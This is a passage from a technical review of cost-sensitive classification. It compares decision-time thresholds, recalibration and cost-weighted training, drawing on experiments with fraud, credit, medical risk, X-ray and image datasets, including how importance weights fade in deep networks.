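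Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure grouping loss as the variance of the true risks among cases with the same score. They also calculate how much harm it can do. Suppose that a false positive costs 1, a false negative costs $r$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let $V$ be the variance, $p$ the observed rate of positives at that score and $t$ the threshold. Then, even after recalibration, grouping adds at most

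$$\frac{1+r}{2}\left(\sqrt{V+(p-t)^2}-|p-t|\right)$$

to the average cost of a case with that score. For the patients who score 0.2, the variance is about 0.015 and the limit is 0.28. The actual harm is close to this, at 4/15 or 0.27, because the hospital needlessly flags 4 patients out of 15. Among those who score 0.8, the variance is three times as large, since 1 patient in 15 has no risk and the others have a risk of 86%. But the limit is only 0.16, and the actual harm is 0.07. Grouping can do the most harm when the score is close to the threshold.

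Feature B also groups unlike patients together. Its score of 0.6 covers some patients with a risk of 86% and others with a risk of 27%. At a threshold of 0.1, the hospital should flag them all, so the grouping does no harm. If both errors are equally bad, the hospital should clear the patients at 27%, so B does badly in that case. Cost-weighted training therefore produced a model that still had grouping loss, but its grouping was harmless at the hospital's threshold.

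To find out when recalibration is enough, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 14 hate speech datasets, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They estimated the harm from miscalibration and from grouping loss separately, then compared these estimates with the gains from recalibrating or further training the models. The miscalibration estimate explained 88% of the variation in the benefit of recalibration. Standard measures of calibration error predicted that benefit very poorly, because they also count errors that don't change decisions. The grouping estimate explained about half of the variation in what further training added beyond recalibration, while the standard measures explained a tenth at most.

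Isotonic regression, one of the simplest recalibration methods, did best in these tests. It replaces the scores with observed rates and never gives a higher score a lower rate. A theoretical reason, from *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), is that isotonic regression is competitive with every other adjustment that keeps the scores in order, for all decision tasks at once.

Grouping loss can be reduced without retraining the whole model. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose dividing cases into regions by their features and recalibrating each score separately within each region. If the hospital uses feature B to define the regions, the 15 patients who scored 0.2 now score either 0.27 or 0, and the average cost over all patients falls from 0.50 to 0.33. In the hate-speech tests, this method brought smaller gains than fine-tuning but used less computing time.

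A model calibrated within many overlapping groups, as well as overall, is called multicalibrated. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proves that such a model can be trained without knowing the costs and then, once adjusted for the costs that apply, do nearly as well as the best model in a chosen class, for any loss in a broad family. Decision-time adjustment can therefore work well even when the individual probabilities aren't exact, but ordinary calibration isn't enough to guarantee it. The guarantee is also relative to the chosen class, which may contain only poor models.

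### Hidden costs, rare cases and limits on error rates

In Elkan's credit card example, the bank can see the size of a payment before deciding whether to approve it. In other decisions, the possible damage is often unknown beforehand. A bank that issues a new card doesn't know how much a fraudster would spend on it, and a chatbot's operator doesn't know what someone would do with a dangerous answer. The decision-maker then needs to estimate both the probability that a case is harmful and the average damage if it is.

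Suppose a false alarm costs the bank 1. An application with a 1% chance of fraud and an average loss of 500 if fraudulent has an expected loss of 5, so the bank should refuse it. One with a 5% chance and an average loss of 10 has an expected loss of 0.5, so the bank should approve it. A single threshold on the probability of fraud would get at least one of these cases wrong. The bank could make the same mistake by using one average loss for every application, if the most expensive frauds look different from the rest.

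In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) train models to produce good decisions rather than the most accurate cost predictions. Their loss measures how much worse a decision turns out because of errors in the predicted costs. They tested it on problems such as finding the fastest route when travel times are uncertain. The benefit generally grew as the model became more misspecified. A linear model trained this way even beat random forests, a much more flexible method, when the true relationship was far from linear.

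Very high cost ratios require large samples. At a ratio of 9,999, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. If an engineer checks 10,000 cases with the same score and finds no positives, the true rate could still easily be above the threshold. It takes about 30,000 cases without a positive to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Cost-weighted training does not make up for the missing data. With a weight of 9,999, a handful of positive examples can dominate the loss, and the model may change a lot if one of them is mislabeled or left out.

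Some organizations limit an error rate instead of stating how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A hospital might decide to miss no more than 1% of pneumonia cases and, within that limit, raise as few false alarms as possible. This is called Neyman–Pearson classification. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's 1933 lemma shows that the best rule ranks cases by how much more likely their features are among the ill than among the healthy. True probabilities of illness give the same ranking, so a threshold is still enough if the model is accurate. The hospital finds the threshold from the model's scores for patients known to be ill.

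A model with only a few distinct scores may be unable to meet the limit exactly. Suppose the hospital uses feature A and accepts missing 10% of cases. Clearing everyone with a score of 0.2 would miss 20%, and flagging everyone would miss none. The hospital could meet the limit by clearing a random half of the patients who score 0.2. Bach and colleagues note that mixing two classifiers at random can produce any pair of error rates on the line between theirs. When the aim is to minimize a total cost, mixing has no advantage, because at least one of the two classifiers does at least as well as any mixture of them.

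A threshold that misses 1 of 100 known pneumonia cases may have a true miss rate well above 1%, because 100 cases is a small sample. To be 95% confident of staying within the 1% limit, the hospital would need to fix the threshold in advance, test it on about 300 known cases, and miss none. For rare diseases or rare kinds of misuse, that many confirmed cases may be hard to find.

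## Experiments on fraud, credit and medical risk data

*Predict then optimize or predict and optimize* is the broadest comparison of the two approaches on business records. Vanderschueren and colleagues used nine public datasets: two on payment fraud, two on direct marketing, two on subscription cancellations, and three on loan defaults. The datasets have between 7,032 and 590,540 records. Positive cases make up 0.16% of one fraud dataset and 27% of one cancellation dataset.

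The cost of a mistake varies from case to case. In the fraud data, investigating a payment costs 10 whether or not it is fraudulent, and missing a fraud costs the full amount of the payment. By Elkan's formula, the probability threshold for investigating is 10 divided by that amount. The bank should investigate a payment of 100 if the chance of fraud is above 10%, and a payment of 1,000 if it is above 1%.

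The researchers trained logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each with three losses. The first was the ordinary logistic loss. The second multiplied each case's logistic loss by the cost of getting that case wrong. The third was the expected cost, calculated by treating the model's score as the probability that it would flag the case.

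The researchers applied nine threshold rules to each of the nine resulting models. Four rules used Elkan's formula, either case by case or once with average costs, each with and without recalibration. Three tuned the threshold on validation data, and the other two set it at the share of positive cases or at 0.5. The researchers tested on each fifth of the data in turn and ran the whole procedure twice.

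The table shows the average savings for five of the rules. A value of 0.41 means the decisions cost 41% less than flagging every case or flagging none, whichever is cheaper.

| Model and training loss | Case-level threshold | Case-level, recalibrated | One threshold from average costs | One threshold, recalibrated | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
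| Logistic regression, weighted | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Logistic regression, expected cost | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Neural network, weighted | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, expected cost | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Boosting, ordinary | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Boosting, weighted | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
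| Boosting, expected cost | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

With case-level thresholds, ordinary training gives the highest savings for networks and boosting, at 0.41 each, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 when they are trained on expected cost. Only logistic regression improves when trained on expected cost, from 0.36 to 0.38, which fits the theory that limited models benefit from including the costs in training. These differences are small for an average over nine datasets. Ignoring the costs altogether lowers savings far more, to only 0.12 for an ordinary network with a threshold of 0.5.

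The models trained on expected cost produce similar savings at almost any threshold. Expected cost is linear in the score, so the score that minimizes it for any case is 0 or 1. Training pushes scores toward these extremes, so moving the threshold between them changes few decisions. This also makes the scores poor probability estimates: the networks' Brier score (the mean squared error of their predicted probabilities) was 0.23 with the expected-cost loss and 0.07 with the ordinary loss.

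### Case-level costs in the weights

Applying the case-level threshold to a weighted network counted the costs twice and cut its savings to 0.13. Using the share of positive cases as the threshold, a common rule of thumb, cut weighted networks' savings to −0.66, meaning their decisions cost 66% more than treating every case alike.

Recalibration brings the weighted networks back to 0.36, still short of the ordinary ones. One likely reason is that the weights differ between cases. If a network has learned its weighted task perfectly, a payment of 1,000 with a 1% chance of fraud and a payment of 100 with a 9% chance both score about 0.5. Recalibration assigns the same probability to equal scores, so it can't separate the two payments.

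This mixing of probability and cost becomes an advantage when the same threshold applies to every case. Weighted networks then achieve savings of 0.39 after recalibration, compared with 0.35 for ordinary networks. An ordinary network's score is only a probability, so a single threshold treats payments of 100 and 1,000 alike. A weighted network can give the larger payment a higher score.

Vanderschueren and colleagues also trained weighted networks on average costs instead of individual ones. With one recalibrated threshold, these networks had savings of 0.34, no better than ordinary networks, so the advantage came from training on individual costs. Such training could matter to a bank whose software accepts only one threshold. It might also help when a case's costs are unknown at decision time, provided that past records include such costs and the features help predict them. The experiments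 didn't test that situation, because the case-level thresholds used costs known in advance.

The averages also don't show that hardly anything worked on some datasets. One of these is a marketing dataset from a fundraising campaign, released for a 1998 data-mining competition. The models trained with costs had an average AUROC of 0.51 on it, meaning that they scored a randomly chosen donor above a randomly chosen non-donor 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Average savings were around zero or slightly negative under every threshold rule.

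### Learning algorithms that respond to weights

Training with costs can beat adjusting the threshold only if it changes what the model learns, which depends on the algorithm. Zhao (2007), in *Instance weighting versus threshold adjusting for cost-sensitive classification*, trained six kinds of classifier on 13 small public datasets at cost ratios of 1:5, 1:1 and 5:1, and drew an ROC curve at each ratio. If weighting has the same effect as moving the threshold, a classifier's three curves should coincide.

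The curves for weighting and threshold adjustment nearly coincided for naive Bayes and differed only slightly for logistic regression and neural networks. For decision trees, decision rules and decision tables, the curves crossed, and each was the best in some range. Zhao therefore considers a threshold adequate for the first three algorithms but recommends weights for the others. Zhao compared the curves visually and didn't total the misclassification costs.

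The result for trees seems to contradict Elkan, who expected rebalancing to have little effect on how they grow. Zhao's trees for a diabetes dataset had very different structures at the three cost ratios. Both could be right, because Zhao used the default settings of the C4.5 algorithm, which prune the tree, while Elkan advised leaving it unpruned and smoothing its probabilities. A pruned tree has fewer leaves, so it produces fewer distinct scores and offers fewer thresholds to choose from.

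Vanderschueren and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of boosted classifiers that also favoured thresholds. One covered 15 versions of AdaBoost, an algorithm that builds a series of simple classifiers, each trained with more weight on the cases earlier ones got wrong. Most versions built the error costs into this process. The comparison used 18 datasets and 21 cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

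Only three versions passed all of the theoretical checks, and one of these was plain AdaBoost with a shifted threshold. AdaBoost's raw scores are systematically distorted, so the researchers recalibrated them on held-out data. The three versions then performed about equally well and beat the other twelve. One version that included the costs in training initially seemed best, but it combined 100 simple classifiers, while the other two typically used about 40. When all three used the same number, none was clearly better. The researchers recommended plain AdaBoost with recalibration and a shifted threshold, partly because it needs no retraining when the costs change. Recalibration used a third of the training data, and it did not help when both errors cost the same.

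A threshold can also be tuned on data, without recalibrating the scores. In *Comparative study of cost-sensitive classifiers*, Ling and Sheng found that this almost always produced the lowest cost among the general-purpose methods they compared. In the nine-dataset study, tuning made no difference for ordinary networks because their probabilities were already accurate enough to use with a threshold calculated from average costs. They saved 0.35 with either threshold.

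Zhou and Liu report a larger advantage for moving the threshold in *Training Cost-Sensitive Neural Networks with Methods Addressing the Class Imbalance Problem*. They trained small networks on twelve two-class datasets, with a cost of 1 for one type of error and a random cost of up to 10 for the other. The average cost relative to a network that ignored the costs was 0.74 with a moved threshold, 0.89 with oversampling and 0.96 with undersampling.

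Part of that gap comes from how they resampled. Their formula makes the final class sizes proportional to the costs, regardless of the original sizes, whereas Elkan's theorem requires multiplying the original sizes by the costs. On a thyroid dataset with 151 cases of one class and 3,012 of the other, their resampling made errors on the rare class count about 20 times as much as the stated costs implied. Oversampling raised the cost on this dataset by 60%, while moving the threshold lowered it by 17%. On the only dataset with equal class sizes, which has 20,000 records, all three methods lowered the cost by 60%.

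### More than two classes

The same methods did much worse on nine datasets with 3 to 19 classes. When every kind of mistake could have its own cost, the average cost relative to an unadjusted network was 0.97 with moved thresholds, 1.17 with oversampling and 2.41 with undersampling.

*On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2006) explains that one weight per class can't always represent the costs. Suppose a hospital sorts patients into healthy, pneumonia and lung cancer. Calling a pneumonia patient healthy is 10 times as costly as the reverse, so pneumonia cases need 10 times the weight of healthy ones. Mistaking cancer for pneumonia is 5 times as costly as the reverse, so cancer cases need 5 times the weight of pneumonia cases, or 50 times the weight of healthy ones. If calling a cancer patient healthy is only 20 times as costly as the reverse, no set of three weights can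 represent all the costs.

Zhou and Liu call such costs inconsistent. To handle them, they train a weighted classifier for each pair of classes and combine the predictions by voting. They tested this method with decision trees on 20 datasets. With inconsistent costs, the usual weights significantly lowered the cost on 7 datasets, while the pairwise method did so on 17 and raised it on one.

The threshold method in the neural network experiments had the same limitation, because it multiplied each class's score by a single number, the sum of that class's costs. Decision theory doesn't require this simplification. A hospital with accurate probabilities can use the full cost table to calculate the expected cost of each diagnosis and choose the lowest, whether or not the costs are consistent. Neither set of experiments tested that rule, so the poor results are weak evidence about how well full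 decision-time adjustment works.

### Balanced training data in medicine

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examines the effects of balancing a medical risk model's training data. It uses records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. The models predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the tumour's size and the number of small growths called papillary structures.

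The researchers fitted logistic regression to the original training data and to three balanced versions. They made one by discarding benign cases at random, another by duplicating malignant ones, and the third with SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones. They also repeated each fit with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

Balancing the training data made almost no difference to how well the models ranked patients, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. But the models trained on balanced data overstated the odds of malignancy by a factor of about 3.7 to 4.5, so a woman with a true risk of 20% would get a predicted risk of around 50%. Elkan's theorem predicts a factor of 4.2, the ratio of benign to malignant tumours in the training data (2,177 to 518).

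At a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary logistic regression correctly classified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. Balancing the data, or lowering the ordinary model's threshold to 0.192, raised the share for malignant tumours to between 69% and 75% and lowered the share for benign tumours to between 74% and 78%. The two approaches reached much the same trade-off, but only the ordinary model kept usable probabilities.

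The inflated risks matter when a doctor chooses a threshold for clinical reasons, such as referring women whose risk is above 30%. If the model inflates the odds by a factor of 4.2, the doctor will refer everyone with a true risk above about 9%. van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the consequences with net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting the false positives by the relative harm that the threshold implies. At thresholds of 30% and above, the models trained on balanced data had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better.

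They also ran simulations covering 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and disease frequency, with 2,000 runs of each. In the scenarios where 1% of patients had the disease, balancing never improved the median AUROC, and discarding healthy patients often lowered it. In a sample of 2,500, discarding enough healthy patients to balance the classes leaves only about 50 patients to learn from. However, the simulated outcomes followed a logistic formula, so logistic regression could represent the true probabilities, and in that case there is no theoretical reason to expect weights to help.

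The same problem can affect more flexible models. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* reports Brier scores for a hospital dataset in which about 11% of patients had the disease. SMOTE worsened the score of XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, from 0.080 to 0.112, and that of logistic regression from 0.076 to 0.130. Predicting an 11% risk for every patient would have scored about 0.10, better than either model trained with SMOTE.

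Some researchers combine several corrections. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* describes using SMOTE together with class weights in a model of deaths from acute heart failure, and warns that such combinations can over-correct and distort the predicted risks. The researchers planned to compare this combination with a single correction and with none.

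### Costs inferred from human disagreement

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) studied error costs that reflect how clear a case is. A classifier makes a serious mistake if it passes an online comment that ten out of ten people call toxic, but either decision is defensible if only six do. The paper set the cost of an error to the logarithm of the ratio between the two vote counts, after adding one to each count. An error on a comment with a unanimous vote of ten therefore costs about seven times as much as an error on one with a vote of six to four.

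The experiments used 1.8 million comments and barn photographs of turkeys that might be injured. For blood pressure records, the severity of an error was the distance from the cut-off for hypertension. For plant photographs, a language model rated how clearly each plant was wild or cultivated. The experiments also used an artificial dataset in which the features almost completely determined the severity of errors.

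The table shows the cost of each method's mistakes as a percentage of the cost of getting everything wrong. The last column is for models trained to predict the cost itself, where the sign of the prediction determines the decision.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Cost-weighted training | Elkan's threshold | Predicting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.91 |
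| Blood pressure | 14.83 | 14.46 | 15.29 | 14.58 |
| Injured turkeys | 4.16 | 3.55 | 3.67 | 3.62 |
| Wild plants | 10.39 | 11.08 | 10.38 | 10.56 |
| Artificial data | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

No method that used the costs, including Elkan's threshold, consistently beat ordinary training on the real datasets. Weighting helped on the turkey data and hurt on the plant data, but the error margins overlapped in both cases. It clearly helped only on the artificial data. Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting is more useful the better the features predict the costs. That would also fit the fraud and credit results, where weighted networks learned to give costlier cases higher scores and then did well with a single threshold.

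Unlike in the pneumonia problem, the costs in their experiment vary with the clarity of the case, and neither type of error is worse by a fixed ratio. An ordinary classifier already does best on clear cases, which are also where errors cost the most. It misclassified 5.3% of the comments but incurred only 1.8% of the possible cost. This leaves little for weights or thresholds to improve, so the result is weak evidence about problems where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

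### Assumed costs and familiar test data

Few of the costs in these experiments came from measuring actual harm. The flat charge of 10 for a fraud investigation comes from an earlier paper, and Zhou and Liu drew their costs at random. A real bank also loses customers when it blocks their payments, and it may not know how many. The experiments generally use the same costs in the methods and in scoring their decisions, so they don't show what happens when the cost estimates are wrong.

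Many of the cost ratios are modest. The highest ratio was 5 in Zhao's study, 10 in Zhou and Liu's, and 100 in the AdaBoost comparison. Results at these ratios may not carry over to a chatbot that has to catch one dangerous request in a million. The older studies also share much of their data. About half of Zhao's datasets appear among Zhou and Liu's, so their agreement on neural networks is not fully independent evidence.

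Most of the experiments split one dataset at random into training and test cases, so both have the same base rate and the same kinds of fraud or illness. This helps both calibrated thresholds and training weights. Cases in actual use can differ from the training cases, because fraudsters change their methods and a new hospital has different patients.

*External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* is a rare exception. It tests models that predict whether stroke patients will reach hospital late. At a second hospital, logistic regression trained with SMOTE had a Brier score of 0.180, worse than the 0.122 without SMOTE. Even the model trained without SMOTE underestimated the odds of delay there by about a quarter. Recalibration improved the SMOTE model's score to 0.123, but it required outcomes from the second hospital's patients, which a hospital adopting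 a new model won't have at the start.

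## Experiments on deep neural networks

Weighting training examples can help a limited model because such a model has to trade errors on one group of cases against errors on another. Many deep networks have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly, so they don't face this trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how weighting affects these networks.

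Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using 5,000 training images of each animal. The class weights ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs, and training ran for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, networks with a heavier weight on dogs classified more test images as dogs. This effect gradually faded, and by the end the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weight.

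The networks also largely agreed about individual images. Byrd and Lipton trained nine networks at each of 17 weights, starting from different random parameters. On a typical test image, 78% of the networks with the same weight gave the same answer. When they took the majority answer at each weight, 82% of the 17 majorities matched. Changing the weight therefore seems to have affected the answers no more than changing the starting parameters, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because taking majorities removes some of the randomness.

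### Why the weights fade

A model with one feature shows the mechanism. Suppose every positive training case has the value 1 and every negative case has the value −1. The model's raw score is $ax + b$, and it treats a case as positive when the score is above zero. If the engineer weights positive cases by $w$, then for any fairly large $a$ the loss is lowest when $b$ is about half the natural logarithm of $w$. This puts the boundary between the classes at

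$$x = -\frac{\ln w}{2a}$$

With a weight of 99 and $a = 5$, the boundary is at about −0.46, almost halfway from the centre to the negative cases. Because the model already classifies every case correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by increasing $a$, which makes its correct answers more confident. At $a = 50$ the boundary is at −0.046. As $a$ grows, the boundary approaches zero whatever the weight. Zero is the maximum-margin boundary, the point farthest from both classes.

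Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the same thing happens to linear models with many features, as long as a linear boundary can separate the training data. The importance weights change how fast training approaches the maximum-margin boundary but not where it ends up. Convergence is slow because the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For nonlinear networks, they proved that under certain conditions the size of the margin doesn't depend on the importance weights. This is a weaker result because two networks with equal margins could still have different boundaries.

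If no linear boundary can separate the data, importance weights have a lasting effect on a linear model. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) compares logistic regression with a small neural network on artificial data shaped like two interlocking moons. After 10,000 epochs, the logistic regression boundary still depended on the weights, while the network separated the moons completely at every weight.

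A clear photograph of a cat or dog is easy to label, but many X-rays are ambiguous, and patients with similar images can have different diagnoses. Byrd and Lipton imitated this ambiguity by mislabeling 5% of the training images in each class. The network memorized the wrong labels, and the importance weights still had little effect by the end of training. A flexible network can therefore separate its training data even when the classes overlap.

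### Stopping early and limiting the parameters

Anything that keeps $a$ small preserves some of the effect. Early stopping ends training before $a$ has grown much. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large parameters to the loss, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored part of the weights' influence. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters, and the weights' influence still faded. Batch normalization, which rescales the values passed between a network's layers, also preserved some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

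This makes the weights hard to interpret. An engineer who sets a weight of 99 and then changes the L2 penalty or the number of epochs also changes the effective cost ratio, and no formula gives the new ratio in advance. Correcting the scores afterwards with the inverse formula is also risky. For a weight of 99, it turns a score of 0.5 into a probability of 1%, which would be badly wrong if the weight's effect had already faded. Recalibrating on held-out data is safer because it measures the remaining distortion.

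Vo repeated the cat and dog experiment with three random starts and weights of up to 128 to 1. By about epoch 230, the networks at every weight classified half of the test images as dogs, the correct share. L2 regularization again restored some of the weights' effect when the training set was balanced. When one animal had up to 16 times as many training images as the other, weights did not correct the networks' bias towards the more common animal, with or without L2 regularization.

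Byrd and Lipton had found the same failure, and they noticed that discarding images did have a lasting effect. Elkan's theorem treats discarding negatives and reducing their weight as equivalent, but they differ on separable data, because only discarding a case stops it from limiting where a separating boundary can go.

Engineers often stop training long before the effect of the weights has faded. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. At the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that it classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights can therefore change what a briefly trained network does, but the experiment does not show whether they improve it.

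### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues argue that weights can do harm even while they still have an effect. They describe training as two tasks, choosing and learning. Choosing turns the information the network has about a case into an output, and learning extracts more information about the case. A weight of 99 leads to the right choices, but it also changes how much learning reduces the loss.

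Suppose a network gives the same output for every X-ray in a group with a 50% risk of pneumonia, but could learn to split the group into two equal halves with risks of 40% and 60%. If both classes have a weight of 0.5, learning the split lowers the average loss by 0.0101. If pneumonia has a weight of 0.99 and health 0.01, it lowers the loss by only 0.0004, or 4% as much, because the best outputs for the two halves are almost the same (0.985 and 0.993).

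The general result comes from the loss that remains when the network gives the best output $s$ for a group with true risk $q$. With weights $w_1$ for pneumonia and $w_0$ for health, it is

$$L(q) = -w_1 q\ln s - w_0(1-q)\ln(1-s)$$

Autor and colleagues show that the slope of this curve is $-w_1\ln s + w_0\ln(1-s)$. The gain from splitting a group into two slightly different ones depends on how sharply the curve bends, so the slope needs differentiating once more. Inserting the formula for the best output gives a curvature of

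$$L''(q) = -\frac{w_1w_0}{q(1-q)\,[w_1q+w_0(1-q)]}$$

The ratio of the curvature for weights of 0.99 and 0.01 to the curvature for equal weights is $0.0198/(0.01+0.98q)$. The table gives this ratio at several levels of risk.

| True risk | Reward for learning, relative to equal weights |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.80 |
| 1% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

Weighting reduces the reward at every risk above 1% and increases it at risks below 1%. Multiplying both weights by 50 would bring the reward at a risk of 50% back above its unweighted level, but Autor and colleagues point out that engineers would then have to take smaller training steps, which cancels the gain. Adam, the training algorithm in their X-ray experiments, makes most of that reduction in step size automatically.

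The derivation doesn't prove that weights lead to worse decisions. With a threshold of 1%, the hospital doesn't need to distinguish a 40% risk from a 60% risk. Weighting rewards accuracy more at low risks, where the decision is close. If a network reached the lowest possible weighted loss with unlimited data, no other training method could beat it on that measure.

Any harm must therefore come from the limits of training in practice. Networks learn in small steps, and the features that separate a 40% risk from a 60% risk may also help separate 0.5% from 2%. If the loss gives little reward for the first distinction, the network may never learn the second. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens.

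### The X-ray and photograph experiments

Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labeled with one disease or with no finding. They trained a 121-layer network to choose among all the labels, giving one disease 99 times the weight of everything else. They compared it with a network trained without this weighting, whose outputs they adjusted afterwards with the same weights. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on photographs from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For each dataset, they put the extra weight on the hardest class for the network, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

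The table shows results on test data, averaged over five training runs of each version. Weighted loss is the quantity that weighted training minimizes, so lower is better. Classification utility is the sum of the class weights of all correct answers, so higher is better.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
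|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All diseases, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjustment after training gave a lower weighted loss in all seven comparisons. In all but infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, the loss was 7% lower and the utility 6% higher. The other differences in utility were at most 4%, and three were 0.1% or less. The results give good evidence that weighting made these networks worse on the loss they were trained to minimize, but much weaker evidence that it led to worse decisions.

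One weakness is that the researchers tested each network repeatedly during training and reported its best result on the test data. A hospital couldn't do that, since it has to decide when to stop training without seeing the test results. This selection can't explain the gap in loss for pneumonia, because the procedure was the same for both methods and the adjusted network had the lower loss at every epoch. It could matter more for the small differences in utility. Only about 0.3% of the images are labeled pneumonia, so the test set would have around 55 of them, and a few of those could change the result noticeably.

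The rarity of pneumonia may also help explain the gap. The training set would hold only about 190 pneumonia images, and a weight of 99 makes the network depend heavily on the peculiarities of each. Nearly all the X-rays probably have a pneumonia risk below 1%, where the table of rewards shows that weighting increases the reward for learning. Autor and colleagues' theory therefore doesn't obviously predict that pneumonia should show the largest gap among the X-ray tasks. Rarity can't fully explain the effect of weighting, though, because CIFAR has as many images of cats and maple trees as of any other class, and weighting raised the loss there too.

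They concede that weighting might give the best incentives when the first stage of learning is very easy. The cat experiment doesn't support this. The pretrained network classified nearly all the cats correctly with either method, but its loss was more than a third higher with weighted training.

Leaving the weights out of training helps only if someone makes the adjustment at decision time. For pneumonia, weighted training clearly beat the unweighted network's raw output on both measures. This is also evidence against the idea that weights simply add noise to training, because the unweighted network should then have done better even without the adjustment.

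### Would recalibration close the gap?

A network can have a high weighted loss because it can't tell cases apart or because its scores are on the wrong scale. Autor and colleagues blame the first cause, but their main comparison doesn't separate the two. They adjusted the unweighted network's outputs by formula but left the weighted network's outputs as they were. If the weighted network was overconfident, recalibration on held-out images could have lowered its loss without further learning.

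The inverse formula can't answer the question, because undoing the weights and then applying them again returns the original output. An appendix mentions fitting a correction to observed outcomes, which could answer it, but no reported experiment recalibrates the weighted network this way. The fairest test would be to recalibrate both networks on the same held-out images and compare them again. In the fraud and credit experiments, recalibration recovered most of what weighted networks had lost, though much of that loss came from counting the costs twice.

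Another appendix discusses earlier work by Caplin, Martin and Marx on networks that only detect pneumonia. Weighting had a statistically significant disadvantage there, but it was too small to matter much in practice. Autor and colleagues infer that the problem grows with the number of classes. A yes-or-no classifier, such as a guard model that only separates harmful requests from harmless ones, would be closer to the earlier study.

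### Losses that shift the score

All these experiments multiply the loss by a weight, but engineers can also build costs into training by shifting the network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) compares this with making the same shift after training.

With two classes and a cost ratio of 99, the decision-time version adds the logarithm of 99, about 4.6, to the positive class's score. The training version subtracts 4.6 from that score when calculating the loss, so the network has to raise the score by 4.6 to reach a low loss. The engineer then uses the scores without the subtraction, so the decisions already reflect the costs.

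When a network gets a pneumonia case badly wrong, a weight of 99 makes that case's effect on the parameter updates 99 times as large. The shift leaves the effect at its normal size but maintains it until the network classifies the case correctly by a wide margin. In principle the shift's influence should also fade on separable data, since 4.6 becomes negligible once the raw scores are large enough. Its advantage must therefore come from how it affects training before that point.

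Menon and colleagues tested both versions on image datasets with some very rare classes. In their altered versions of CIFAR, the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. They wanted errors on every class to count equally, so they based the shifts on how common each class was. The table shows the average error rate across classes, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
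|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Shift after training | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Shift after training, tuned | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Shift in the loss | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

Without tuning, the shift in the loss did slightly better than the shift at decision time on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, tuning the size of the decision-time shift put it ahead by three percentage points. That comparison favors the decision-time shift, because the researchers used its best possible setting and did not tune the shift in the loss. With a deeper network and longer training on iNaturalist, the untuned versions were practically equal, at 30.1% and 30.2%.

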